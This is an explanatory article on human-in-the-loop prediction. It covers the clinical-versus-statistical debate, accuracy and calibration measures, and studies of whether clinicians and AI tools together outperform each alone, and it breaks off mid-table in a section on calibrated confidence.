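# Human-in-the-loop prediction: how people and models can correct each other

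## Expert judgement and statistical prediction

Human-in-the-loop prediction combines a person's judgement with a statistical model to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will bleed again, a defendant will come back to court, or a borrower will repay. The model works from recorded data. The person usually sees most of the same data, plus some information the model doesn't have. The hope is that they make different mistakes, so that each can catch some of the other's.

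Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. To decide whether to admit him or send him home, doctors commonly use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and a few facts of medical history. The recommended threshold for admission is 2, and this man scores 1. But the doctor wants to keep him in because he looks grey and says he has been taking handfuls of painkillers for a bad back, neither of which is an input to the score. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied this decision in 3,617 patients at a large academic hospital system. They argue that the doctor might be right because a doctor can examine the patient, while a risk score has only the structured data in the record. However, a long line of evidence favours scores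 over doctors' judgement.

### The clinical-versus-statistical debate

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole from Illinois prisons. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted the outcomes. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier comparison of expert judgement with statistical prediction.

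By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if a person combined the facts in their head, and statistical (later authors often say "mechanical") if a fixed procedure combined them, so that the same facts always gave the same answer. Either method could use subjective impressions as inputs. In every study the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

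The result was hard to dismiss because the clinicians often had more information than the statistical models. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. A simple equation made the same predictions from an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

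*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled the research on human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate, and they substantially outperformed the clinicians in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl tallied the same 136 studies more simply. They called a result decisive if the gap between formula and clinician was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal, and 8 favoured the clinician. Those eight had no profession or subject in common that would suggest where clinicians do better.

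This is strong evidence about whether people or formulas predict better, but weaker evidence about how well they would predict together, because every study scored the person alone against the formula alone. The pool also excluded any study in which each side had data that the other lacked, which is where one would most expect them to help each other. In nearly half the studies the two tied, but two judges with the same hit rate may be wrong about the same people or about quite different ones, and comparing averages cannot show which.

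Grove and Meehl were impatient with practitioners who replied that they simply "use both" expert judgement and statistical prediction. Someone assessing a parole applicant or a candidate for dental school has to combine many facts into one prediction, so a practitioner who uses both methods needs to explain how.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that clinicians can beat a formula in one clear kind of case. For example, a formula might use a professor's age, field and temperament to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows that he broke his leg this morning would be sensible to disregard that prediction. The formula would not account for broken legs, because hardly any of the professors in the original data would have had one. The broken leg is side information, meaning something a person knows about a case that is not in the model's input data.

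The example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the matter. Most of what people know about a case is weaker evidence. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go on each of 1,000 evenings, and he goes on 900 of them. On five of the other 100, he has a broken leg. If a friend overrides the formula on only those five evenings (an override is a final decision by the person that departs from the model's recommendation), the number of correct predictions rises from 900 to 905. If the friend also overrides it on 50 evenings when the professor seemed tired, and tiredness has no bearing on whether he goes, about 45 of those overrides will make a right prediction wrong and about five will make a wrong prediction right. The total then drops to about 865.

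The broken leg example and the 136 studies are consistent. A single fact can be a better guide than a good formula, but people with many extra facts can still predict less accurately than the formula because they give too many of those facts the weight of a broken leg. The doctor's case is hard because grey skin and a week of painkillers are stronger evidence than a hunch but less decisive than a broken leg.

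### Ten patients, and how to score a prediction

Deciding which judge is better requires a measure, and the choice of measure matters. Here are ten invented patients with the same complaint. A model gives each a probability of a serious bleed, and a rule admits everyone at 50% or above. The doctor decides independently whom to admit. Patient 1 is the man with the painkillers.

| Patient | Model's probability | Rule | Doctor | Serious bleed? |
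|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | home | admit | yes |
| 2 | 20% | home | admit | no |
| 3, 4, 5 | 20% | home | home | no |
| 6, 7, 8 | 60% | admit | admit | yes |
| 9, 10 | 60% | admit | admit | no |

A model is **calibrated** if, among the cases given probability *p*, the outcome occurs in a share *p* of them. Here one of the five patients at 20% bled, and three of the five at 60%, so the model is calibrated. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. A model can rank them perfectly with probabilities that are all far too high, as the cardiac surgery review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* explains. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities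 by 100 would not change the ranking of the women, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no major surgery. Conversely, a model can be calibrated without ranking patients at all. Four of our ten patients bled, so a model that gave all ten a probability of 40% would be calibrated but would be no help in choosing between them.

**Squared error** penalizes both faults. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, averaged over patients, with a bleed counted as 1 and no bleed as 0. Lower is better. The model in the table has a squared error of 0.20, and the one that gives everybody 40% has 0.24. Van Calster and colleagues call squared error a proper measure, meaning that no other probabilities can beat the correct ones on average. In the group with a true risk of 20%, for instance, a forecast of 20% has an average squared error of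 0.16, while forecasts of 0% and 40% both have 0.20.

**Covariance** measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the model's probabilities and the outcomes, that is 0.20 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.04. A positive value means that higher probabilities go with more bleeds, and zero means no linear relation. The 0.04 also equals the gap between the two squared errors above. For a calibrated model, the reduction in squared error compared with quoting the average risk to everyone always equals the covariance between its probabilities and the outcomes.

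The remaining measures apply to yes-or-no decisions, and all of them come from four counts.

| | Rule | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds admitted (true positives, TP) | 3 | 4 |
| Bleeds sent home (false negatives, FN) | 1 | 0 |
| Others admitted (false positives, FP) | 2 | 3 |
| Others sent home (true negatives, TN) | 4 | 3 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of bleeds that a judge catches, TP/(TP + FN). It is 75% for the rule and 100% for the doctor. **Specificity** is the share of patients without a bleed that the judge sends home, TN/(TN + FP). It is 67% for the rule and 50% for the doctor. **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is 70% for both.

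Accuracy has a well-known weakness when the outcome is rare. If 20 patients in 1,000 bleed, a rule that sends everybody home is 98% accurate and catches no one. For this reason Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the **Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

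The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between decision and outcome, which is their covariance rescaled to run from −1 to +1. A coin toss has an expected MCC of 0. If everybody is sent home, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman show by a limiting argument that 0 is the sensible value there too. Among the ten patients, the rule has an MCC of 10/√600, or about 0.41, and the doctor has an MCC of 12/√504, or about 0.53.

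### Equal accuracy, unequal costs

The rule and the doctor disagree on only two patients, and each is right about one, so their accuracy is the same. But the rule's mistake is to send patient 1 home when he is about to bleed, while the doctor's is to keep patient 2 in hospital for an unnecessary night.

To compare these, one has to weight them. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer, *p*, reaches 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that doctors who use this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour operated on, so they value the benefit of treating a cancer at nine times the harm of operating needlessly. With that ratio, operating is worthwhile when 9 × *p* is greater than 1 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 10%. The weighting is itself a matter of judgement, and clinicians from different countries gave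 thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% (19 needless operations per cancer treated) to 40% (three for every two).

If the nine-to-one ratio is applied to the ten patients, a missed bleed counts as 9 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. The rule's one missed bleed and two false alarms then add up to 9 + 2 = 11 units, and the doctor's three false alarms add up to 3. The rule and the doctor are equally accurate, but the rule's errors do almost four times as much harm.

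Some of that is due to the threshold, not the model. At nine to one, the rule should admit at 10% rather than 50%, and it then admits all ten patients for a total loss of 6. The doctor still does better, but by much less, so a study that compared the doctor with the 50% rule would have overstated the doctor's advantage. MCC does not help here, because its value stays the same if the labels "positive" and "negative" are swapped, so it cannot reflect that one error is nine times as bad as the other. Van Calster and colleagues go further and class all such yes-or-no measures as improper at most clinically relevant thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with Chicco and Jurman's advice to prefer MCC across all scientific fields. MCC is a reasonable way to test whether a doctor's decisions carry any information about outcomes, which is how Alur and colleagues use it, but choosing who should decide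 requires knowing how bad each kind of error is.

### Four ways to use both

The doctor's judgement about patient 1 differs from the model's prediction. What happens to him depends on which of four basic arrangements the hospital has for using the two together.

*The model advises the person.* The doctor sees the model's 20% estimate, considers it and decides. Courts use risk scores the same way, with a judge reading a defendant's score before ruling on bail. The person can always override the model, so the result depends on how well they judge when to do so.

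*The person's judgement is an input to a model.* A doctor, for example, records an impression, and a formula combines it with the other information. An early example is Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, some of them highly interpretive, and the scale added the items up with fixed weights. According to figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff's own overall predictions. The clinical impressions were evidently informative, but the staff were much worse than the scale at combining them.

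*A rule sends each case to either the model or the doctor.* This is called deferral. The hospital might let the model decide the kinds of cases where its record is good and have the doctor decide the rest. Patient 1 then does well only if the rule sends patients like him to the doctor, and someone has to write the rule before knowing which patients will bleed.

*The two exchange revised judgements.* If the doctor says 70% and the model gives 20%, each updates after seeing the other's answer, perhaps several times. The model can do this only if its builders designed it to accept the doctor's answer as new data. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, call the broader category of such methods "communication-based collaboration" and distinguish it from routing.

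These arrangements share much of their mathematics. Rastogi and colleagues study weighted averages of the two judgements. With equal weights, the combined estimate for patient 1 is 45%. Routing is the extreme case in which one judgement gets all the weight. The aim of each arrangement is complementarity, a joint result better than either the person or the model achieves alone. Rastogi and colleagues describe the evidence on whether such systems achieve this as mixed.

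A person deciding with a model's advice can make two opposite errors. **Automation bias** is accepting a model's wrong advice that one would have rejected on one's own judgement. The doctor was about to admit patient 1, so sending him home because of the 20% would be automation bias. The opposite error is rejecting good advice, which psychologists often call **algorithm aversion** when it reflects a general distrust of models. The model was right that patient 2 could go home, so a doctor who sees the 20% and admits him anyway may be showing algorithm aversion. The two patients look much alike at the bedside, so simply telling doctors to trust the model more, or less, will tend to reduce one error but increase the other.

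The rule and the doctor both wrongly admit patients 9 and 10, but the doctor would have admitted them without any model, so these errors are not automation bias. To tell such errors from automation bias, a researcher has to know what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, and ordinary hospital records seldom contain that.

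## When a person and a model together beat both

Of the ten patients with a possible bleed, the rule and the doctor each judged seven correctly. Suppose the doctor sees the model's estimates before deciding, still admits patient 1, but sends patient 2 home. The pair then judges eight patients correctly, one more than either did alone, so it achieves **complementarity** in accuracy.

**Augmentation** is a weaker result, requiring only that the person does better with the model than without it. At another clinic, the doctor might be right for 60% of patients, the model for 80%, and the doctor with the model's advice for 75%. The model augments the doctor, but the model alone would be right for more patients. If *H*, *M* and *T* are the scores of the person, the model and the two together, augmentation requires *T* > *H*, while complementarity requires *T* > max(*H*, *M*).

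*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that many studies of people working with AI test only for augmentation, meaning whether the pair does better than the person alone. This makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the model could be used alone, the pair has to beat the model to justify involving a person.

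### Evidence from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Studies in the clinical-versus-statistical debate had not measured the pair. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. Those papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

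Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a small correction for bias. Dividing by the spread puts experiments that measured accuracy, error or quality on one scale. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people's scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

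On average, the pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation. They did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than the better of the two members alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the test just described, the pairs would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better member alone.

The complementarity results vary widely around the average. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of that variation, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments. Complementarity was fairly common: of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks that measured accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive.

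How well the pairs did depended heavily on whether the people or the AI was stronger alone. In 121 of the 370 comparisons, the people outscored the AI, and the pairs beat both on average (*g* = 0.46). In the other 249, the AI was stronger, and the pairs fell well short of it (*g* = −0.54), although they still did better than the people alone.

These two sets of experiments might differ in other ways too, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that held most other things constant. Participants from the same pool used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who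 are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, so this skill would matter a great deal.

The type of task also mattered. Most of the effect sizes (336) came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among options or gave a number. On average, the pairs did worse than their better member in these tasks (*g* = −0.27). The other 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text, where the pairs did better on average (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses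 between the two.

Only three of the experiments fixed in advance who would do which part. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the model classified an image if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided. Dividing the work in advance doesn't always help, and three experiments are too few to say how often it does.

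Two features that had attracted much research made no significant difference. Pairs did about equally badly against their better member whether or not the AI explained its output (*g* = −0.25 and −0.21). They did somewhat better when the AI displayed its confidence (−0.12, compared with −0.29 without), but that gap could be due to chance.

The 0.64 average for augmentation is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published and did not correct for this. They found no such signs for complementarity. Many of the experiments also used a single measure of overall accuracy. A radiologist who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disastrous misses would count as a loss, even though a hospital might gladly accept that trade.

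The age of the evidence is a larger limitation. The search ended in June 2023, so every experiment predates the models now in use. Average complementarity rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, although the later figure is not clearly different from zero. The results for creation tasks are probably the most outdated. In those tasks, the pairs' gain over the AI alone (1.07) was about twice their gain over people alone (0.52), which suggests the AI was usually the weaker member. If the model writes better than its partner, the gain could become a loss. The finding that results depend on which side is stronger is more likely to still hold, because part of it is simple arithmetic.

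### Eight patterns of right and wrong

An average score can't show why a pair gained or lost. That requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice, which an experiment can record. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical data sets in which clinicians gave a yes-or-no answer on their own, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final answer.

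The person's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight patterns. The table gives the counts for two of the studies. Labels mark the six patterns in which the final answer differs from at least one of the other two. K means the person *kept* their answer against the model's, S means the person *switched* to the model's answer, and B means *both* agreed but the final answer was different. A plus sign means the final answer was right.

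| Label | Person's first answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K+ | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| K− | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| S+ | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| S− | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| B+ | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| B− | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
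| | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

The pair and the model can differ in accuracy only because of cases in which the final answer departs from the model's. The pair gains one correct answer for each K+ and B+, and loses one for each K− and B−. The same reasoning applies to the pair and the person, with S in place of K. In numbers of correct answers,

*T* − *M* = (K+ − K−) + (B+ − B−)

*T* − *H* = (S+ − S−) + (B+ − B−)

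Complementarity requires both lines to be positive (Theorem 4 in the paper). Equivalently, K+ − K− and S+ − S−, the gains from settling disagreements well, must each be larger than B− − B+, any net harm from abandoning answers on which person and model agreed.

In many arrangements, if the person and the model give the same answer, that is the final answer. Campagner and colleagues call this **agreement**. B+ and B− are then both zero, and two simple conditions remain.

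- **Human correction** (K+ > K−): when the final decision follows the person against the model, the person is right more often than not.
- **Model correction** (S+ > S−): when the final decision follows the model against the person, the model is right more often than not.

Given agreement, a pair achieves complementarity if and only if it meets both conditions (Theorem 1). The two conditions are still sufficient if people sometimes break agreement by abandoning an answer they share with the model, as long as these changes turn wrong answers into right ones at least as often as the reverse.

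Human correction generalizes Meehl's broken-leg example. The friend who also overrode the formula whenever the professor seemed tired did not meet this condition, with a K+ of about 10 and a K− of about 45.

If the model is more accurate than the person, only human correction needs checking (Proposition 2). A more accurate model is right in more of the disagreements than the person is, so S+ and K− together exceed S− and K+ together. If K+ is also greater than K−, then S+ must exceed S−, which is model correction. By the same reasoning, if the person is more accurate, only model correction needs checking.

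In other words, if the person keeps every answer the two sides agree on, the pair beats both members when the person settles more disagreements correctly than either side would if its answer were always used. If the model is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the person has to settle more than 80 correctly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem showing that the person can't work out how to do this from the two sides' overall accuracies alone.

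This makes it possible to test Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation for the hotel reviews and the birds. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the people and the AI made errors independently and that participants always kept their answer when the AI agreed with it. In the hotel task, the AI would be right in about 69% of disagreements, and the overall accuracy of 69% implies that participants settled only about 60% of them correctly. In the bird task, the people would be right in about 61% of disagreements, and participants settled about 86% correctly. The share they had to settle correctly to beat the better of the two alone was only slightly lower for the birds, but they were much better at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. That supports the suggestion that being good at a task makes people better at judging advice about it.

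### Knee scans and bowel lesions

In the knee study, radiologists read scans of 120 knees with advice from a simulated AI. Over 1,548 readings, their first answers were right 76% of the time, the AI's answers 80%, and their final answers 77%. The advice raised their accuracy by only one percentage point, leaving it three points below the AI's.

The shortfall arose when the radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer. Of the 507 disagreements, they switched to the AI's answer in only 67, and 46 of those switches were right, so model correction held. They kept their own answer in the other 440 and were right in 202 and wrong in 238, so human correction failed. Complementarity had to fail too, because the AI was the stronger side and the radiologists almost never improved on an answer they shared with it. Across all the disagreements, the AI was right in 284 (56%) and the radiologists'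 final answer was right in 248 (49%), about the same as if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

In a study of 21 endoscopists, advice from a working AI tool made their answers more accurate than either their own first answers or the tool's. They assessed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. Their first answers were right 77% of the time, the tool's 73%, and their final answers 80%. They disagreed with the tool 2,572 times. In those cases, their first answers were right 58% of the time and their final answers 69%. They were right to keep their first answer 954 times and wrong to keep it 251 times. They were right to switch 827 times and wrong to switch 540 times.

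Some of this gain may not come from the tool's corrections. The endoscopists ended up with 359 more correct answers than they began with, and a net 287 of those came from switching to the tool's answer. The other 72 are the difference between 245 cases in which both were wrong and the endoscopist changed to the right answer, and 173 in which both were right and the endoscopist changed to the wrong one. The tool's agreement is unlikely to have prompted these changes, so part of the gain may come simply from looking at the clip a second time. A group that took a second look without advice would settle the question, but the published counts don't include one.

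### The dominance trap

The table below covers all seven data sets. The first three columns of figures are accuracies. The last two, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of cases in which clinicians kept their view when the AI contradicted it. The first of these two columns covers cases where the clinician was right, and the second covers cases where the AI was right.

| Study | AI | Person | Model | Together | Correct views kept | Wrong views kept |
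|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding potential | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
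| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

In all seven studies, people working with the AI did better than people alone. In the first four, the AI was stronger than the people, and the pair did no better than the AI alone. In the last three, the clinicians were stronger, and the pair beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same division in their much larger collection of studies.

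Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the first four studies a **dominance trap**. They argue that a strong AI can lead clinicians to rely on it too much and stop catching its errors. The final columns of the table don't fit that explanation well. In the four failed studies, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their correct views when the AI was wrong, so they were hardly deferring to it. They failed because they also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong views. The colorectal endoscopists were the most deferential group. They gave up 36% of their correct views to bad advice, which is automation bias, but still achieved complementarity because they gave up 77% of their wrong ones.

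A person working with a strong AI can do worse than the AI alone, but the cause seems to be arithmetic rather than passivity. The stronger the AI, the more often it is right when it disagrees with the person, so a person who stays equally stubborn makes more bad overrides. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The doctor accepts 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, choosing correctly three times in four in both situations. The pair gets 75 cases right, while the AI alone would have got 80, because the doctor's overrides were right 15 times and wrong 20 times.

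This also explains why relying on advice sensibly, by the usual test, is different from achieving complementarity. A person passes the test if they accept more of the good advice than they reject and reject more of the bad advice than they accept. The doctor with 100 disagreements passes but makes the pair perform worse than the AI alone. The clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study fail, since they rejected good advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times, but they performed better than the AI, and the pair did better than either alone.

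Campagner and colleagues suggest several remedies, including adding friction to slow people down and making them commit to a judgement before they see the advice. All seven studies already made clinicians commit first, and the clinicians in the four failed studies needed to accept more of the AI's corrections, not fewer. Another of the paper's suggestions, that the AI signal which particular answers are uncertain, fits the evidence better because it would help clinicians choose which advice to reject.

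In five of the seven studies, the AI was simulated, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a working system. A real tool might fail on blurred images, for example, which a clinician could learn to recognize, while a simulated one might fail on cases with no such clue. Both studies with a real AI were successes, but two studies are too few to tell whether using a real AI was the reason, and one of them, on spinal X-rays, had only 288 readings.

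The theorems' equations are also only a way of counting. They hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions, so the seven data sets could not have contradicted them, although Campagner and colleagues describe one of the studies as "empirical validation" of Theorem 1. The data do show which kind of correction failed and by how much, but only afterwards, because nobody can count good and bad overrides until the true answers are known.

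### When the model is far ahead

In the seven clinical studies, the AI led the clinicians by at most 11 points. The gap was much wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. According to a report for the Korean news site iNews24, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

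These figures are for the system and the doctors working separately, but they show how hard complementarity would be to achieve. The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so the doctors with reference materials could have been right where it was wrong in at most 17%. Even then, the system would have been right and the doctors wrong in 64%. Exactly one side would have been right in 81% of the hard cases, and it would have been the system in 79% of those (64 out of 81). To improve on the system, doctors choosing between the two diagnoses would have to choose correctly in more than 79% of the cases where exactly one was right.

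That is the most favourable assumption for the doctors. If the doctors and the system made their errors independently, only the doctors would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the system would be right in about 53%. The threshold would then rise to 90%. If doctors also tend to get wrong the cases that the system gets wrong, the threshold is higher still.

Human correction is now much harder to achieve than model correction. If errors are independent, then when the doctor and the system disagree and one of them is right, the doctor is right only about one time in ten. Model correction therefore takes no judgment, because a doctor who always switches to the system's answer in these cases will be right about nine times in ten. For human correction, the doctor's overrides must be right more than half the time. The doctor has to pick out the few disagreements that resemble the broken-leg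 case and accept the system's answer in nearly all the others.

If their errors were independent, a doctor who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would still raise the score from 83% to about 89%. But the gain depends on doctors being better on at least some cases. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarizes a relevant proof by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. They divide cases into types and assume that the pair's error rate on each type lies somewhere between those of its members. The pair then cannot beat both members if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. Doctors may still be better on some type of case despite an average gap of 47 points, but a gap that large makes that less likely.

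The real gap is probably narrower than 47 points. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch objected that the doctors were general physicians, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulated, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the evaluation did not establish patient outcomes. Simulation matters for complementarity in particular, because the doctor has no patient to look at and sees only what the case's author included. A written case may leave out side information that might make an override right, such as the grey skin that worried the doctor about patient 1. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could test complementarity directly if it also scores doctors who use the system.

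### How useful a goal is complementarity?

Some critics think that beating the better member is too low a standard, and others that it is the wrong kind of standard altogether.

Ferrario argues that high-stakes decisions may call for a stricter benchmark, which uses the better of the two answers in each case rather than the answers of whichever member was better overall. In the colorectal study, at least one of the endoscopist and the tool was right in 87% of readings, so the pair's 80% falls short of this benchmark. Ferrario proves that a pair that always picks one of the two answers can never beat the benchmark, since the best it can do is pick the better answer every time.

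Averaging a person's estimate with a model's can beat both when the task is to estimate a quantity. If an operation will last 50 minutes, and the surgeon expects 40 while a model predicts 65, their average of 52.5 is closer than either. But averaging can't beat both on a single yes-or-no outcome, because the average lies between the two probabilities and so can't be closer than both to 0 or 1. If a doctor gives a 70% chance of bleeding to a patient who later bleeds, and a model gives 20%, the average of 45% is worse than the doctor's prediction.

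A standard that most arrangements cannot meet even in principle works better as an upper limit than as a test of success. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time. Choosing perfectly between their answers and the model's would have added about 10 percentage points, and the pair's total gain was about a third of that.

A more basic objection is that complementarity only describes past cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that computing it requires the true outcomes, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to trust about the next case. Complementarity also measures only relative accuracy, so a person and a model who are each right 30% of the time achieve it if they reach 40% together, even though that is too inaccurate to use. And an overall gain can hide a loss for some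 group of patients.

Their remaining objection is that complementarity doesn't account for the time and effort of working together. Their example is a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a speaker-recognition tool compare voices in recordings. Both are accurate and they usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy. But each extra round of comparison takes the examiner's scarce time, and the examiner must document it well enough to hold up under cross-examination in court. This extra work delays investigations and adds to the backlog of trials.

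To take account of this, Ferrario and colleagues define a net gain, Δ − λ*c*. Here Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better member, *c* is the amount of time or other resources that working together takes, and λ is the least improvement that the institution will accept per unit of those resources. The endoscopists and their tool gained about 3.4 correct answers per 100 clips over the endoscopists alone. Suppose that consulting the tool takes an extra half minute per clip, or 50 minutes per 100 clips, and that the clinic wants at least one more correct answer for every 30 minutes. The clinic then requires 50/30, or about 1.7, extra correct answers, so the net gain is 3.4 − 1.7 = 1.7. If consulting the tool took two minutes per clip, the requirement would be 6.7 and the net gain would be negative, so the clinic would be worse off despite achieving complementarity. Choosing λ is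 a matter of judgement, like choosing how many needless operations to accept for each cancer treated.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is still useful as evidence of a pair's reliability, but should not be the goal. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a dermatologist and an AI can rarely check the reasoning behind it. On their account, the patient is justified in accepting the diagnosis if the dermatologist and the AI, working in their usual way, form a reliable process. One sign of this is a record showing that the pair has outperformed both the person and the model alone. Other signs are validation under the conditions of actual use and institutional practices such as training, audits and control of software updates.

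On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a model that makes no mistakes would be perfectly reliable, even though no pair can beat such a model. The pair that reached 40% has complementarity but is still unreliable.

The reply deals well with the complaints about cost and low standards, because it no longer treats every gain as a success. It answers the complaint about looking backward less fully. A good record supports the next decision only if the model, the people and the kinds of cases have stayed much the same, and Ferrario and colleagues accept that an update to the model can weaken that support. Even when they have stayed the same, the record describes the pair as a whole. It may give a patient good reason to accept the pair's diagnosis, but a doctor who disagrees with the model about patient 1 still has to work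 out which of them is right.

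## Why calibrated confidence does not show whom to trust

When a doctor and a model disagree about whether a patient will bleed, following whichever is more confident can make the pair less accurate than either would be alone. This can happen even if both are calibrated, meaning that of the patients to whom either one gives an 80% chance of bleeding, 80% do bleed. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that every fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities carries this risk, unless it in effect always follows the same member of the pair.

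### The same probabilities at two hospitals

Suppose ten patients come to each of two hospitals. At both, the doctor and the model each predict a bleed when their own estimated probability of one is above 50%.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Bleeds at hospital A | Bleeds at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
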